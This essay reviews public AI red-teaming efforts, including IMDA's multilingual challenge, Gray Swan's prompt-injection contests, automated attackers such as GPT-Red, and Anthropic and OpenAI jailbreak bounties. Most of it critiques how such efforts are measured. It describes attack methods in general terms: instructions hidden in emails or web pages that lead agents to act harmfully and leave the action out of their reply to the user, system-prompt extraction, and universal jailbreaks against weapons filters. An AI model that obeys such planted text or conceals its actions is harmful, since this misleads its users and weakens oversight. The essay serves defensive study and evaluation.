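| Exploiting gaps in a model's grasp of a language | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Writing text in unusual forms | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using social conventions or claims of authority | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Disguising the request as another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

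These rates include failed attempts, so they are more informative than the 2024 figures. The difference between English and regional languages varied by type of attack. One kind worked much better in regional languages, another worked somewhat better, and disguised requests worked about equally well in both. Attacks that used social conventions worked better in English. IMDA's commentary is sometimes hard to reconcile with its numbers. For example, it describes the English apps as consistently putting their safeguards first when faced with disguised requests, but those requests succeeded in 46% of attempts.

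The comparison has other weaknesses. The regional figures average several countries, so they combine languages that may have little in common. People may also have done better in whichever half they did second, because they had already practised the same challenges. Success against a simulated app with deliberately simple defences also doesn't show that a bank's chatbot would fail in the same way.

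The most striking comparison is also the least reliable, because two published accounts of it conflict. A tester needed 58 attempts to extract the text from one app in English but only one in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, shows a complicated argument as the successful English prompt and a simple question as the Khmer one, but the full report, published in June, states that the tester used the same question in both languages. If the prompts differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

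Even if they were identical, the result came from one tester and one app. More than 80 testers and seven apps gave over 560 pairs of English and regional results, any of which could have produced a dramatic contrast. The full report also contains a run in which the same Khmer question failed against the same app when the hidden text was different. The case is a good reason to test the app again in English and Khmer, perhaps a hundred times each, but it can't show that Khmer is 58 times easier to attack.

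The testers' observations suggest that knowing one language well does not necessarily help with testing in another. Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within half an hour, but had less success when they tried their Vietnamese prompts on apps in other languages, such as Malay. Testers from Singapore did better with everyday Malay than with formal translations from English, so a developer that only translated its English tests would miss some failures. IMDA recommends that developers involve native speakers and test each language separately. The apps were simulations, so there was no product to fix, and any benefit depends on whether companies follow that advice.

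### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises, including DEF CON 2023, and warned that some uses of red-teaming come close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them safer. The paper aimed the phrase at anyone who presents red-teaming as a cure for every risk, particularly to satisfy regulators, though people often apply it to public events. It also accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

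Several of its criticisms do apply to public exercises. People with little time choose tasks where success is easy and may leave more complicated risks untested, which fits the popularity of the credit card task at DEF CON. Companies rarely gave enough detail to show whether they had dealt with the problems testers found. None of the six exercises led a company to withhold a model, and outsiders who recommend withholding one usually have no power to enforce it.

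That last criticism is less convincing than the others. Many flaws call for a better filter or a clearer warning, and a company can respond sensibly by making those changes without cancelling a release. The same paper found that in all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. So the exercises were finding real problems, even if the public could not tell what happened next.

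*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, asks whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". DEF CON 2023 gave companies thousands of conversations to study, while most participants got less than an hour with a chatbot. The study argues for involving the public more widely in evaluating AI's harms, not just in testing systems that companies have already built. For example, someone who thinks a school should not use an AI tutor at all can't express that view by jailbreaking the tutor.

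The organisers agree that red-teaming has limits, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* says it is no "silver bullet", but they reply that public exercises also have other purposes. The paper argues that such events bring in people who know the norms of the places where AI will be used, and help smaller companies that can't afford their own red teams. AI Village wanted to introduce more security experts to AI. It modelled its approach on an earlier DEF CON programme that had persuaded wary medical device makers to work with hackers. Mislove hoped that the 2023 event would help make regular outside testing normal. McGregor and colleagues note that software companies and hackers took decades to develop a productive relationship, and wanted AI developers to start building one before relations turned hostile.

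Some evidence supports the claim about training. In two days at DEF CON, the security engineer and Shea-Blymyer both went from single jailbreaks to well-documented flaws. The participant who blogged about CAMLIS went from an open online exercise to meeting developers and government officials within weeks. But these are only a few people, and success stories are the ones that get told. A better test would count how many of the 2,244 participants from 2023 went on to report a flaw elsewhere and compare them with similar people who couldn't get a seat.

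Wider participation is worthwhile in itself if the public should have a say in how companies test AI. It is a weaker reason for a developer to spend staff time on a public event, because a beginner can learn a lot from finding a flaw the company already knows about. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* suggests a format that might serve both the public and developers, in which a crowd gets open-ended instructions, more time and better resources, and experts judge the results. It found no example among its six cases. The ARIA pilot and CAMLIS together probably came closest, with an open qualifying round over several weeks followed by intensive work for the best performers, but the report on the findings remains unpublished.

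## Prize competitions, and how crowds compare with automated attackers

Online prize competitions give a better idea than public events of what a crowd can do with time and a financial motive. They run for weeks and pay for results, whereas public events rarely give a tester more than an afternoon. Their organisers also log failed attempts as well as successful ones. Two of the largest took place on the Arena, a website where Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, invites anyone to attack AI models in simulated settings.

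### Two contests on the Arena

The first contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. It had 44 target behaviours, each of which would break one of an agent's rules. For example, a shopping agent was not supposed to buy a gun for a 14-year-old, and an agent acting as a medical clerk was not supposed to reveal another patient's records. Nearly 2,000 participants attacked 22 models, either by chatting with the agent or by hiding instructions in something it would read. They did not know which model was which.

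The contest offered prizes for the most successes, for speed, for being the first to break a particular model in a particular way, and for beginners who managed a single success. According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people shared $171,800. The top ten participants also got fast-tracked job interviews with Gray Swan and with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that was the contest's main sponsor.

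Software judged the entries first. Participants who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model, and then to people at UK AISI. Because participants had no reason to appeal decisions in their favour, most of the remaining mistakes were probably failed attacks that the software had counted as successes. In one case, participants had to make an agent speak French against its instructions, and the judge accepted a reply that repeated one French word a hundred times. The paper gives several such examples but does not estimate how many of the successes were false.

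The second contest, held in late 2025, had 41 scenarios, all of them prompt injections (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The participant played a stranger who controls one email, file or web page that an agent will read. The attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, not reveal this in its final reply. For instance, an agent checking someone's inbox for urgent messages might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would have no reason to report anything, so developers are unlikely to hear about such failures from ordinary users.

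| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Target behaviours | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate, most to least robust model | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

In the second contest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the attack success rates as an upper limit on how often a single hidden message would work in practice.

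The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the second contest could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judgement, and they made 67,634 submissions. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. A table in the paper on the first contest gives success rates of 27.1% for prompt injections, 5.7% for attacks in chat and 12.7% overall, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%, so the table must be counting something other than attempts.

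### What a straight line means

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the number of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts. The curves rose in nearly straight lines until the end of the contest, so a late attempt was about as likely to succeed as an early one. This suggests that participants still had ways to succeed when the contest ended, because the curves would have flattened if the crowd had been using up a model's failures.

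A single flaw could produce this line, so it doesn't show that the models had a vast number of undiscovered flaws. Nobody repaired the models during the contest, so a method that worked early on would still work later. Someone who found a method that succeeded 3% of the time could keep repeating it with small changes and add successes at a steady rate without discovering anything new. The researchers removed duplicates only when the text was identical, so changing one word was enough to make an attack count again.

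The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how far successful attacks can outnumber discoveries. Participants made about 19,600 attempts on the model and succeeded about 1,670 times. They broke it at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, so more than 1,600 successes came in scenarios where someone had already succeeded. Some of those may have used new methods, but we can't tell how many from the total. A running count of distinct methods would be more useful to a developer, and it could have leveled off in the first week.

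Several models' curves became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that someone had found an effective method, which people then reused. For two models, the curve steepened around the time people discovered methods that worked in many scenarios. These increases in slope are probably better evidence of a new flaw than the steady climb before and after them.

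The top five participants in the first contest tied on 924 "unique breaks" each, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. If a unique break is a new pairing of model and behaviour, there were 968 possible pairings, and each of the five covered 95% of them alone. The identical scores suggest that they had run out of pairings that counted. By that measure, the other participants could add very little to what any one of the five had found.

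### Who supplied the best methods

In the second contest, the 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of both the attempts and the successes. Contributions from Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 were almost as uneven.

Ideas were concentrated among even fewer people than effort was. The researchers looked for groups of successful attacks that used nearly identical text and worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, all from one person. Each of the next three groups also came from a single person. The fifth, which worked in three scenarios, had several contributors.

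Gray Swan could not have hired those four people instead of running the contest, because it had no way of knowing who they would be. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company recruiting security testers would probably have overlooked. An open contest is partly a way to find such people, and the organiser can then invite them back. Gray Swan also runs private tests in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

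The four may not have invented their methods. Similar wording shows that the attacks in a group have a common source, but that source could have been a technique already in circulation. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have drawn on the same known techniques.

### Why attacks on the strongest models worked on the others

After the second contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern for the first contest.

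This is probably because developers have trained the strongest models to resist simpler attacks. Attacks that still work on them tend to exploit a weakness that most models share, perhaps in how they prioritise instructions from different sources. Weaker models have the same weakness and fewer defences around it. An attack that works on a weak model may only exploit a gap that other developers closed long ago.

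Some of the effect could come from easier scenarios, however. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and those were presumably among the easier ones. If so, even ordinary attacks written for them would do well against any model. Comparing attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenario would separate the two explanations. Luck also matters, since many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had beaten.

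If the explanation is right, one successful attack on the most robust model could be more informative than fifty on the least robust, and organisers could offer a larger prize for it. Developers of weaker models would also learn a lot from attacks that beat the strongest one, though its own developer would learn little from attacks on theirs.

Shared weaknesses also limit what a developer can achieve by blocking particular wordings. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do after it has read untrusted material. For example, a calendar assistant might need the user's confirmation before deleting anything, which would help even against an attack nobody has thought of yet.

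### Who received the attacks, and what they did with them

The companies that sponsored the first contest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, received all of its attack data. In the second contest, each participating company received only the attacks on its own models and on models whose weights are public. The complete data went to UK AISI and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

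This keeps companies' weaknesses from their competitors. But it also means the maker of a weaker model doesn't receive the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, which would probably be the most useful to it. That company can ask Gray Swan to run the full set against its model, and would then learn its score but might not see the attacks behind it. The public received the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model.

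CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws lessons mainly about measurement. Participants successfully attacked every model, but some models were far more robust than others, and more capable models were not always safer. CAISI thinks such comparisons can help customers choose a model to use as an agent. It also values contests because people adapt their attacks to each defence, which a fixed set of test questions can't do. It plans to use the data in its own security tests and in advice on future contests. The paper does not identify any flaw that was new to a developer, or any repair.

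Once a contest has produced a set of attacks, rerunning them is cheap. The organisers of the first contest reused 4,700 attacks on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Most models broke their rules for nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers estimated that computing for their experiments in transferring attacks between models cost around $1,000, a small fraction of the prize money.

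But recorded attacks go out of date, so a model that resists them may still fail against new ones. *GPT-Red* reports that when OpenAI ran the human attacks from the second contest on GPT-5.6, a model from 2026, none worked, and the one apparent success was a grading error. OpenAI had kept these attacks out of the model's training so that they could serve as an independent test. But GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. The Decoder points out that even at that rate, a good number of attacks get through when someone tries hundreds or thousands of times.

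Some evidence also suggests that a developer can receive an attack without learning enough from it. OpenAI says GPT-Red discovered one family of attacks on its own, and describes the family as new at the time. But contestants had used attacks of the same general kind in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI was among the sponsors that received the data. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released later that year, resisted only 5.2% of the attacks in an evaluation based on this family. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%.

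GPT-Red's versions of the attack were probably more sophisticated than the contestants', and OpenAI may have dealt with the simpler ones earlier. Still, the crowd had pointed to the weakness long before OpenAI had a good defence against GPT-Red's versions. A machine that could produce such attacks in bulk for training seems to have made that defence possible.

### The relaunch of October 2026

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, which was again about prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the amount in late 2025. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until November 2.

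The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The targets in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, were chatbots. Participants could break some of them within minutes, and clever participants could usually break even the best-defended within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the tester has to set up the web page, file or forum post that the agent will come across.

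The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them interested. The new Arena offers permanent beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing. Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the example of the lawyer from Melbourne supports his claim.

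### An early comparison of people and automation

If capable testers are becoming scarce, developers have more reason to automate the attacks. The largest early comparison of manual and automated attacks is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). It analyses 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free website where people try to extract hidden text from language models or otherwise defeat their safeguards. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Some typed every message, while others wrote programs to send them.

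Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. These figures treat all of a user's attempts at a challenge as one. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

When users took on a challenge, they tried automation only about 5% of the time. In just over half of the cases where they tried it, they also worked by hand. The mixed approach succeeded 63.1% of the time and pure automation 76.9%. Mulla and colleagues still recommend a mixture, in which people think of a promising approach and programs try variations. The recommendation is sensible, but these success rates don't support it.

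Manual work had the higher success rate on five of the 30 challenges. The rates were 41% by hand and 25% with automation on Librarian, and 33% and 27% on Extractor. But only about four users automated Librarian, so one more success among them would have reversed the result. The other three differences are also too small, or rest on too few people, to mean much. At the other extreme, nobody solved Popcorn or Deeptweak by hand, while about half of those who used automation did.

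Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. This is partly because people have little reason to write a program for a problem they can solve by hand in two minutes. Mulla and colleagues also suggest that people do better on tasks that call for creativity and programs do better on tasks that call for systematic search. Their evidence is inconsistent, because in their own comparison of solving times, people were faster on the tasks the paper classifies as systematic search.

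#### Why the gap may not be due to automation

The main difficulty is that users chose their own method, so the study can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the person using it. Someone who can write a program to attack a language model, and thinks the challenge is worth the trouble, is likely to be more skilled and determined than the average visitor, and might also have done well by hand.

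How the researchers identified automation makes this worse. They had no direct record of who used a program, so they inferred it from behaviour. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and language models to help label the rest. A visitor who sent three messages and gave up would therefore count as a failed manual attempt.

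Automated sessions could succeed much more often than manual ones simply because they include more attempts. The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts for an automated session and 8.0 for a manual one. The automated figure can't be right, since 868 sessions of that length would add up to about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the study. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts. If every attempt, manual or automated, had a 1% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed 8% of the time and a session of 72 would succeed 52% of the time, even though the program was no better at writing attacks.

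Mulla and colleagues also work for Dreadnode, the company that built Crucible, so they had a stake in the results. Their study is decent evidence that automation helps committed attackers keep going, but weak evidence of how people and programs compare with equal effort.

### A comparison from 2026

The programs on Crucible are an earlier generation of automated attackers. In late 2024, OpenAI wrote that such attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that didn't work. Since then, developers have built attackers from their most capable models. OpenAI expects these newer attackers to keep improving as the underlying models do.

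GPT-Red is the best-documented example. OpenAI trained it by having it attack a group of models that were learning to defend themselves at the same time. When it trained against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow kind of attack, much like a crowd whose members all think alike. With a variety of defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Gray Swan's second contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Even GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training in red-teaming, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test attacks and revise them.

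The 13% is probably an average success rate over individual human attacks, many of which people may have written for other models. *GPT-Red* describes its measure as an average success rate, and 13% is too low to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person beat GPT-5.1. Gray Swan's collection includes 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario, so people must have succeeded in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about a third. The true share was probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the last part of the contest and participants could attack it in fewer scenarios.

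GPT-Red is very likely the better attacker in these scenarios, but its lead over the crowd is smaller than the headline figures suggest. It also did well outside simulations, when OpenAI set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulated version, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new one to sell at a very low price, and cancel another customer's order.

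### Why a fair comparison is hard

Comparing GPT-Red with the average contestant doesn't show how it compares with skilled people. The contest's 464 participants included both beginners and the person whose method worked in 21 scenarios, while GPT-Red is a specialized model whose training took about as much computing power as the final training stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models. A comparison with the ten best contestants would be more useful to a developer choosing between GPT-Red and human testers.

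The number of attempts matters just as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The first method was counted as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the rival was judged on a single reply. With 392 tries, a method that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, at a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was harmful.

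Judging errors can also distort a comparison. The same researchers describe two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is right 80% of the time about each. If the judge tends to miss successful attacks on one system and to count failed attacks as successes on the other, it could report success rates of 46% and 60%. People and machines write different kinds of attack, so a judge might easily make different errors on each kind.

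*IH-Challenge* (2026) shows how much human attackers' success rates depend on whether they are measured per task or per attempt. OpenAI had 127 remote workers in the United States attack a small model and a more robust version of it. Against the original, they succeeded in 36.2% of tasks but only 1.5% of attempts. Against the more robust version, they made more attempts per task (52 compared with 33) and succeeded in 11.7% of tasks and 0.4% of attempts.

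In the study, OpenAI usually offered a bounty of $510 for each group of 17 testers who attacked the same system in the same type of task. If it paid out the whole amount, the bounty came to about $80 per successful tester against the original model and $260 against the more robust one, before any wages. Gray Swan's prizes cost far less, at 10 to 15 cents per attempt, but only because most contestants earned nothing. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who designed the tasks and dealt with disputes.

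Whether people or automated attackers are better value depends on whether money or the number of attempts is limited. If a person's attempt costs $1 and works 2% of the time, while a machine's costs one cent and works 0.1% of the time, a budget of $1,000 buys 20 successes from people and 100 from the machine. But if the target locks out anyone who fails ten times, the person has an 18% chance of getting in and the machine has 1%. A developer testing its own model doesn't have to worry about lockouts, so it benefits from the machine's cheaper attempts. But an automated attacker as elaborate as GPT-Red costs a great deal to train, which makes sense for a company that will use it on every new model and much less sense for a hospital with one chatbot.

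### Should automation replace testers or support them?

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argue that companies should use automation to help human testers work better, not to replace them. They fear a repeat of what happened in content moderation, where social media companies automated the removal of harmful posts to save money and time. The remaining moderators had to work faster without more support, and many left or sued. The software also wrongly removed pictures of women breastfeeding, and Facebook's systems failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

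Zhang and colleagues draw three lessons from this. Tools should help testers develop skill, for example by exposing newcomers to disturbing material gradually. Testers should keep control over decisions that need judgement, while software handles the obvious cases or makes upsetting images less realistic. Companies should keep some work that doesn't scale, such as having people examine cases one at a time, because local norms and politics affect what counts as harmful.

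The argument for human testers is strongest for flaws that people disagree about. Judging whether a reply insults a religious minority in Myanmar requires someone who knows the country, and an automated attacker that relies on a poor judge will only produce wrong answers faster. The argument is weaker for prompt injection, because a computer can check whether an agent deleted a calendar. GPT-Red shows that machines can also find ways to cause this without a person directing each attempt. A company that insisted on human testers for prompt injection would spend more money and find fewer flaws. Automation can also spare people some unpleasant work.

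The point about developing skill holds even where machines outperform people. If companies stop employing human attackers because GPT-Red is better on average, fewer people will learn to attack models, and fewer will be able to notice what GPT-Red misses. Fredrikson's remarks suggest that the number of skilled people is already falling.

Neither Gray Swan's contests nor OpenAI's comparison tested whether people notice kinds of failure that an automated attacker would miss. The organisers had already chosen the agents, the place where an attacker could intervene and the action that counted as a failure, so attackers only had to find words that worked. A better test would give a crowd and an automated attacker the same new product and the same budget, without a list of targets. The developer's staff could then count how many of each side's findings were new to them.

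## Bounties that companies pay for flaws in their own models

In a bug bounty, one developer picks the target, judges the reports and sets the price, whereas contest organisers such as Gray Swan pick targets for several companies at once. A bounty's rules therefore show which flaws the developer is willing to pay for. The best-documented bounties are a series that Anthropic has run since 2024 to test successive versions of one safeguard.

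### Two tests of one safeguard

The safeguard, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, is a set of filters that screen users' prompts and the model's answers. They block material that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted subjects, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden ones, such as recipes for mustard gas, and had a language model generate examples of both.

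Anthropic wanted to know whether outsiders could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a safeguard across a set of forbidden requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Someone without scientific training can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they would need detailed, reliable answers to nearly all of their questions.

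Anthropic advertised the first test in the summer of 2024, offering access to an unreleased version and up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It received 800 applications. A Claude model scored the applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 became active. They had two months to get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Software compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and accepted it if it scored at least half as high for detail. For most of the test, participants could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

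None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six, but none answered more than five when Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave. Anthropic paid $95,000, almost all of it for partial successes.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic ran a demonstration in which anyone could try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 13,960 people tried it. The company's main figures cover only the 339 who passed at least one level. Those 339 people held more than 300,000 chats in about 3,700 hours.

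On the third day of the challenge, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two had combined several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic eventually rewarded all four entrants, paying $55,000 in total.

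| | 2024 test | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | By application, 405 invited | Open to anyone |
| Participants counted | 183 active | 339 who passed a level |
| Estimated effort | About 4,700 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours over one week |
| Task | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one revision per report | Automatic grading |
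| Answered every question | Nobody | Four entrants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The filters had also changed. The 2024 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a version aimed at chemical weapons that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The demonstration presumably used this version, which was likely easier to get past because it blocked less.

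Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. People learned from the automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also didn't change the filters during the week, whereas in a real product it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. The two tests differed in so many ways that we can't tell whether the public succeeded because of the crowd, the feedback or the weaker filter.

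### Why "nobody succeeded" is weak evidence

Luck could also explain the difference. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, as they did in the demonstration, they would still find none in 4,700 hours about 28% of the time. Finding none in 4,700 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 1,600 hours. These calculations treat all hours as equal, although an expert probably achieves as much in one hour as a beginner does in many.

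The prototype's refusal rate makes its record even less impressive, because a filter can stop every attack by blocking every message. The rules may also have held testers back. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants got paid once they obtained answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and might have found more powerful attacks with more incentive to continue.

A later round provides more direct evidence that a large paid crowd can miss existing flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to a newer version of the safeguard without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

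The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that success required a single universal jailbreak. He wrote that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps (Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*).

Sharma and colleagues answer with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). They call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent. It also assumes that the attacker is a complete novice who needs help with every step, while a chemist stuck on one step would need only one answer.

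The demonstration supports Willison's objection. Two entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions without using what Anthropic defines as a universal jailbreak. Someone who wanted the information would have had all of it. Universal jailbreaks are still the worst case, because somebody can write one down and pass it to people with no skill.

### What Anthropic learned and changed

Some of the most useful findings were about flaws outside the filters. Anthropic discovered that one apparent universal jailbreak, reported in 2024, depended on a mistake in how the company had connected the filter to the model. Better training of the filter would not have fixed that mistake. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack the whole system.

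That advice has limits, because outsiders can only attack the versions of a model they can reach. In August 2026, *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms that its contractors used. A bounty hunter could have attacked the public version throughout those months without learning of the gap.

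The 2024 participants also exposed weaknesses in the grading. Long, technical answers could earn points without explaining how to do anything dangerous, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the highest-scoring reports were much less useful than their scores suggested. In the demonstration, the grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that regrading would have changed only 0.26% of results.

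The original safeguard used separate filters for questions and answers, and further testing revealed attacks that exploited the separation. Anthropic's main change was to replace both with a single filter that reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. Anthropic later added a first check that uses little compute, so that the more compute-intensive filter examines only suspicious conversations.

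Some of the demonstration's successful methods were the same general kind of attack as those that led to this redesign. Anthropic knew about such attacks before the demonstration, because it had trained its filters to catch some examples. The public therefore probably didn't reveal a new type of weakness, but it did show that the existing defence could fail. Cunningham and colleagues do not credit the demonstration for the redesign, so the connection is plausible but undocumented.

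Anthropic ran further bounty rounds on each new version. In the following figures, an attack is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Queries | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks reported from the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
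| Combined filter with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | None |

At the rate for separate filters, the three newer versions would have produced about 19 high-risk attacks between them. They produced eight, which is decent evidence of improvement. The evidence for the final version alone is weaker, because at the old rate a round of its size would have produced about four high-risk attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The final version also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its record was not the result of blocking nearly everything, as the 2024 prototype's was.

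The comparison isn't perfect, because Anthropic changed the bounty along with the filters. For the last two versions, it raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and replaced four of the eight questions. It also gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and found that submissions improved. Other organisers could easily do the same, which would save both testers and judges time.

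### What the current programmes pay for

Anthropic now runs a permanent version of this bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to the company's latest model and filters. A separate bounty covers ordinary security flaws in Anthropic's code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to report those by email and doesn't mention a reward.

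One of OpenAI's three bounty programmes, the Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March and mainly covers agents (OpenAI, 2026). For example, a researcher can report hidden text on a web page that makes someone's agent leak their private information, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Other harmful actions by agents qualify if the harm is plausible and material. The programme excludes jailbreaks, and any other way around OpenAI's content rules that has no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. The top payment is $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn.

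OpenAI has a programme for biology much like Anthropic's. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a bounty for one model into a permanent private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The largest bounties are for conventional security flaws. From November 2026, OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). This includes a base payment of up to $100,000, plus bonuses for well-written reports and for researchers with a good record. For most critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT, the base payment is up to $30,000. Earlier in the year, OpenAI paid three researchers $6,500 for finding a way into employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal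 code repository, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026). The researchers had spent almost $3,000 on AI to find it.

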